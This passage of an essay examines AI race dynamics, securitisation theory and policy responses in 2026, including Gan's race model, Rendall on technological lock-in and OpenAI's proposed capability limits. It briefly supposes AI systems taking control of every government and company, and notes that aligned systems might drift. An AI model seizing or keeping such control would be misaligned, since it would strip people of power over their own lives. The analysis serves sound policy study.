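Companies face a similar problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each choose how much computing power to put into making AI more capable. A company that speeds up gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the added risk. In the main scenario, the companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they had to follow a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent.

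The 75 per cent is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison matters more than the totals. In the model, if every company has to raise the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5 to 25 per cent but keeps racing, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent. A single company that slows down achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

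Gan finds one alternative to a rule, which is for every company to publish its discoveries at once. None could then get ahead, and all would slow to the common pace. But companies have little reason to do this, and it would also help foreign rivals.

In an experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option immediately brought faster progress and more money, but built up a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The results, together with a model of how strategies spread, suggest that unsafe choices can result from early habits, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind, not only from a taste for risk. Participants bore the risk of their own choices, whereas AI developers would impose much of it on other people,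 so a selfish developer would have even less reason to be careful.

### Why great powers seldom act on threats to humanity

If a pause could benefit everyone, governments' failure to agree on one needs explaining. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues developed a theory of *securitisation* in the 1990s. They argued that an issue becomes a security matter when someone presents it as a threat to the survival of something people value, and an audience accepts exceptional measures to deal with it. Buzan and Wæver later used the term *macrosecuritisation* for the same process on a scale larger than the state. In its widest form, it means treating something as a threat to all humanity that justifies exceptional joint measures.

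The political scientist Nathan Sears studied why such efforts keep failing. According to the abstract of his dissertation, reproduced in *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, the outcome depends mainly on whether the great powers agree or are rivals. The Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan fits this explanation well. By contrast, both superpowers joined the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but those chemicals had substitutes and gave neither side a military advantage.

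Sears's explanation could become circular, because a failure to agree is itself a sign of rivalry. Matthew Rendall's *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) adds two reasons why governments may fail to act on a real danger, one of which is timing. In his summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, Rendall writes that leading scientists wanted international control of atomic energy in the 1940s, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, armies and alliances depended on the bomb, and it had become difficult to get rid of.

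The other reason is that leaders can easily leave a rare catastrophe to somebody else. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent each year, a president who serves four years has a 96 per cent chance of leaving office without one, but the chance of at least one war over a century is 63 per cent. Each government gets most of the benefit of deterrence but passes much of the danger on to later generations and other countries. Rendall calls this a "tragedy of the uncommons".

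Voters do little to correct it. Surveys from the Cold War and since suggest that many Americans and Russians have believed a nuclear war could well kill them, but most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. They tended to see it as a distant danger they could do nothing about.

Rendall concludes that if countries keep relying on nuclear weapons, they will eventually use them. This follows if the yearly chance of nuclear war stays above some fixed level, but not if the chance keeps falling fast enough. Nobody has shown that it is falling that fast.

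Rendall doubts that building a safe superintelligence would end the danger of losing control of AI, because alignment may be a long, untidy process and an aligned system may not stay aligned. He borrows Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's comparison of AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the one before, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. A climber who cares mainly about the near future will always be tempted to go one rung higher.

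Delaying restrictions is also more tempting with AI than with nuclear weapons, because AI already helps doctors and programmers. A government that restricted it would give up visible benefits to prevent a disaster that might never happen.

### Humanity and the individual

The definition of human security covers most of this danger. The Commission on Human Security wanted to protect people from severe and widespread threats, and an AI that killed everyone would be such a threat. Neither the narrow nor the broad version of the definition would give any reason to ignore deaths on that scale.

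But humanity is a different referent object from the individual. *Existential security* (Sears, 2020) proposed a separate framework that takes humankind as the thing to be secured and its survival as the core value. The framework also includes future generations. Extinction would prevent all future people from existing, a loss that counts of harm to people now alive leave out.

Humanity might also lose control of AI without anyone dying. Suppose AI systems ran every government and company, and people were healthy, rich and free to do anything except change how they were governed. King and Murray's measure of human security might show almost no loss, provided people kept the minimum political freedom it requires. But these people would hardly be secure by the standard of Ogata and Sen's commission, which wanted people to have power over their own lives.

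Individuals may also have good reason to put other dangers first. A 1 per cent chance of AI killing all eight billion people in the next ten years would mean an expected eight million deaths a year, well below the 22 million preventable deaths from accidents and illness that the Commission on Human Security estimated for 2001. A 5 per cent chance would mean 40 million a year, well above that estimate. Nobody knows the probability well enough to choose between these figures, whereas health ministries know quite well how many children a vaccine saves. A poor country can reasonably spend its money on vaccines, but that does not excuse inaction by the few governments that could slow a race with little harm to anyone's health.

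Emergency measures to protect humanity can also endanger people. In *Existential security*, a response to Sears, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether his framework would safeguard humanity or globalise power. Population policy offers a precedent. In the 1960s and 1970s, many experts described population growth as a threat to the whole world. In 1976–77, during a state of emergency, Indian officials sterilised more than eight million people, many under pressure or by force. The worldwide famines that the most pessimistic experts had predicted did not occur.

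Limits on AI could start with a few large data centres, which inspectors can find without watching ordinary people. But Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available computers. A ban might then require governments to monitor millions of private machines, and officials could use that power against their opponents. This is a good reason to insist on courts, expiry dates and public records from the start. It would also be a reason to use the early years, when a few inspectors might be enough, to learn how to make AI safe.

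### Where the main actors stand in late 2026

GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports that the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan calls winning the AI race a national security and economic imperative. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and find that his administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. The Chinese government has not publicly adopted the goal of winning the race, and in July 2025 it proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI.

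Trump accepted some voluntary safety measures on 29 September 2026, when he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the chip designer Nvidia and five AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast companies may develop AI. In Gan's model it would not slow the race, because each company would still gain just as much by speeding up, though audits could make development somewhat safer.

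Two months later, two of the people running the race called for limits on it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported competition but wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

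Altman and Brockman went further than most accounts of alignment, writing that even if an AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". On this view, solving alignment would not be enough, and AI capability would still need some limit.

A limit on AI models needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores for better predictions. Calculating it takes little computing power, but a company could give a model better tools or train it to carry out long tasks without improving its score. Like the tonnage limits on battleships between the wars, a limit based on perplexity might push competitors towards whatever it did not measure.

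The proposal is closer to Gan's common rule than the September accord is, because it would restrict what every company builds. It is still a weak signal of OpenAI's own intentions, since OpenAI gives up nothing until the other companies agree. Competing companies that agreed to hold back a product might also break competition law. They would probably need a government to approve and enforce the limit, but the government best placed to do so is trying to win the race.
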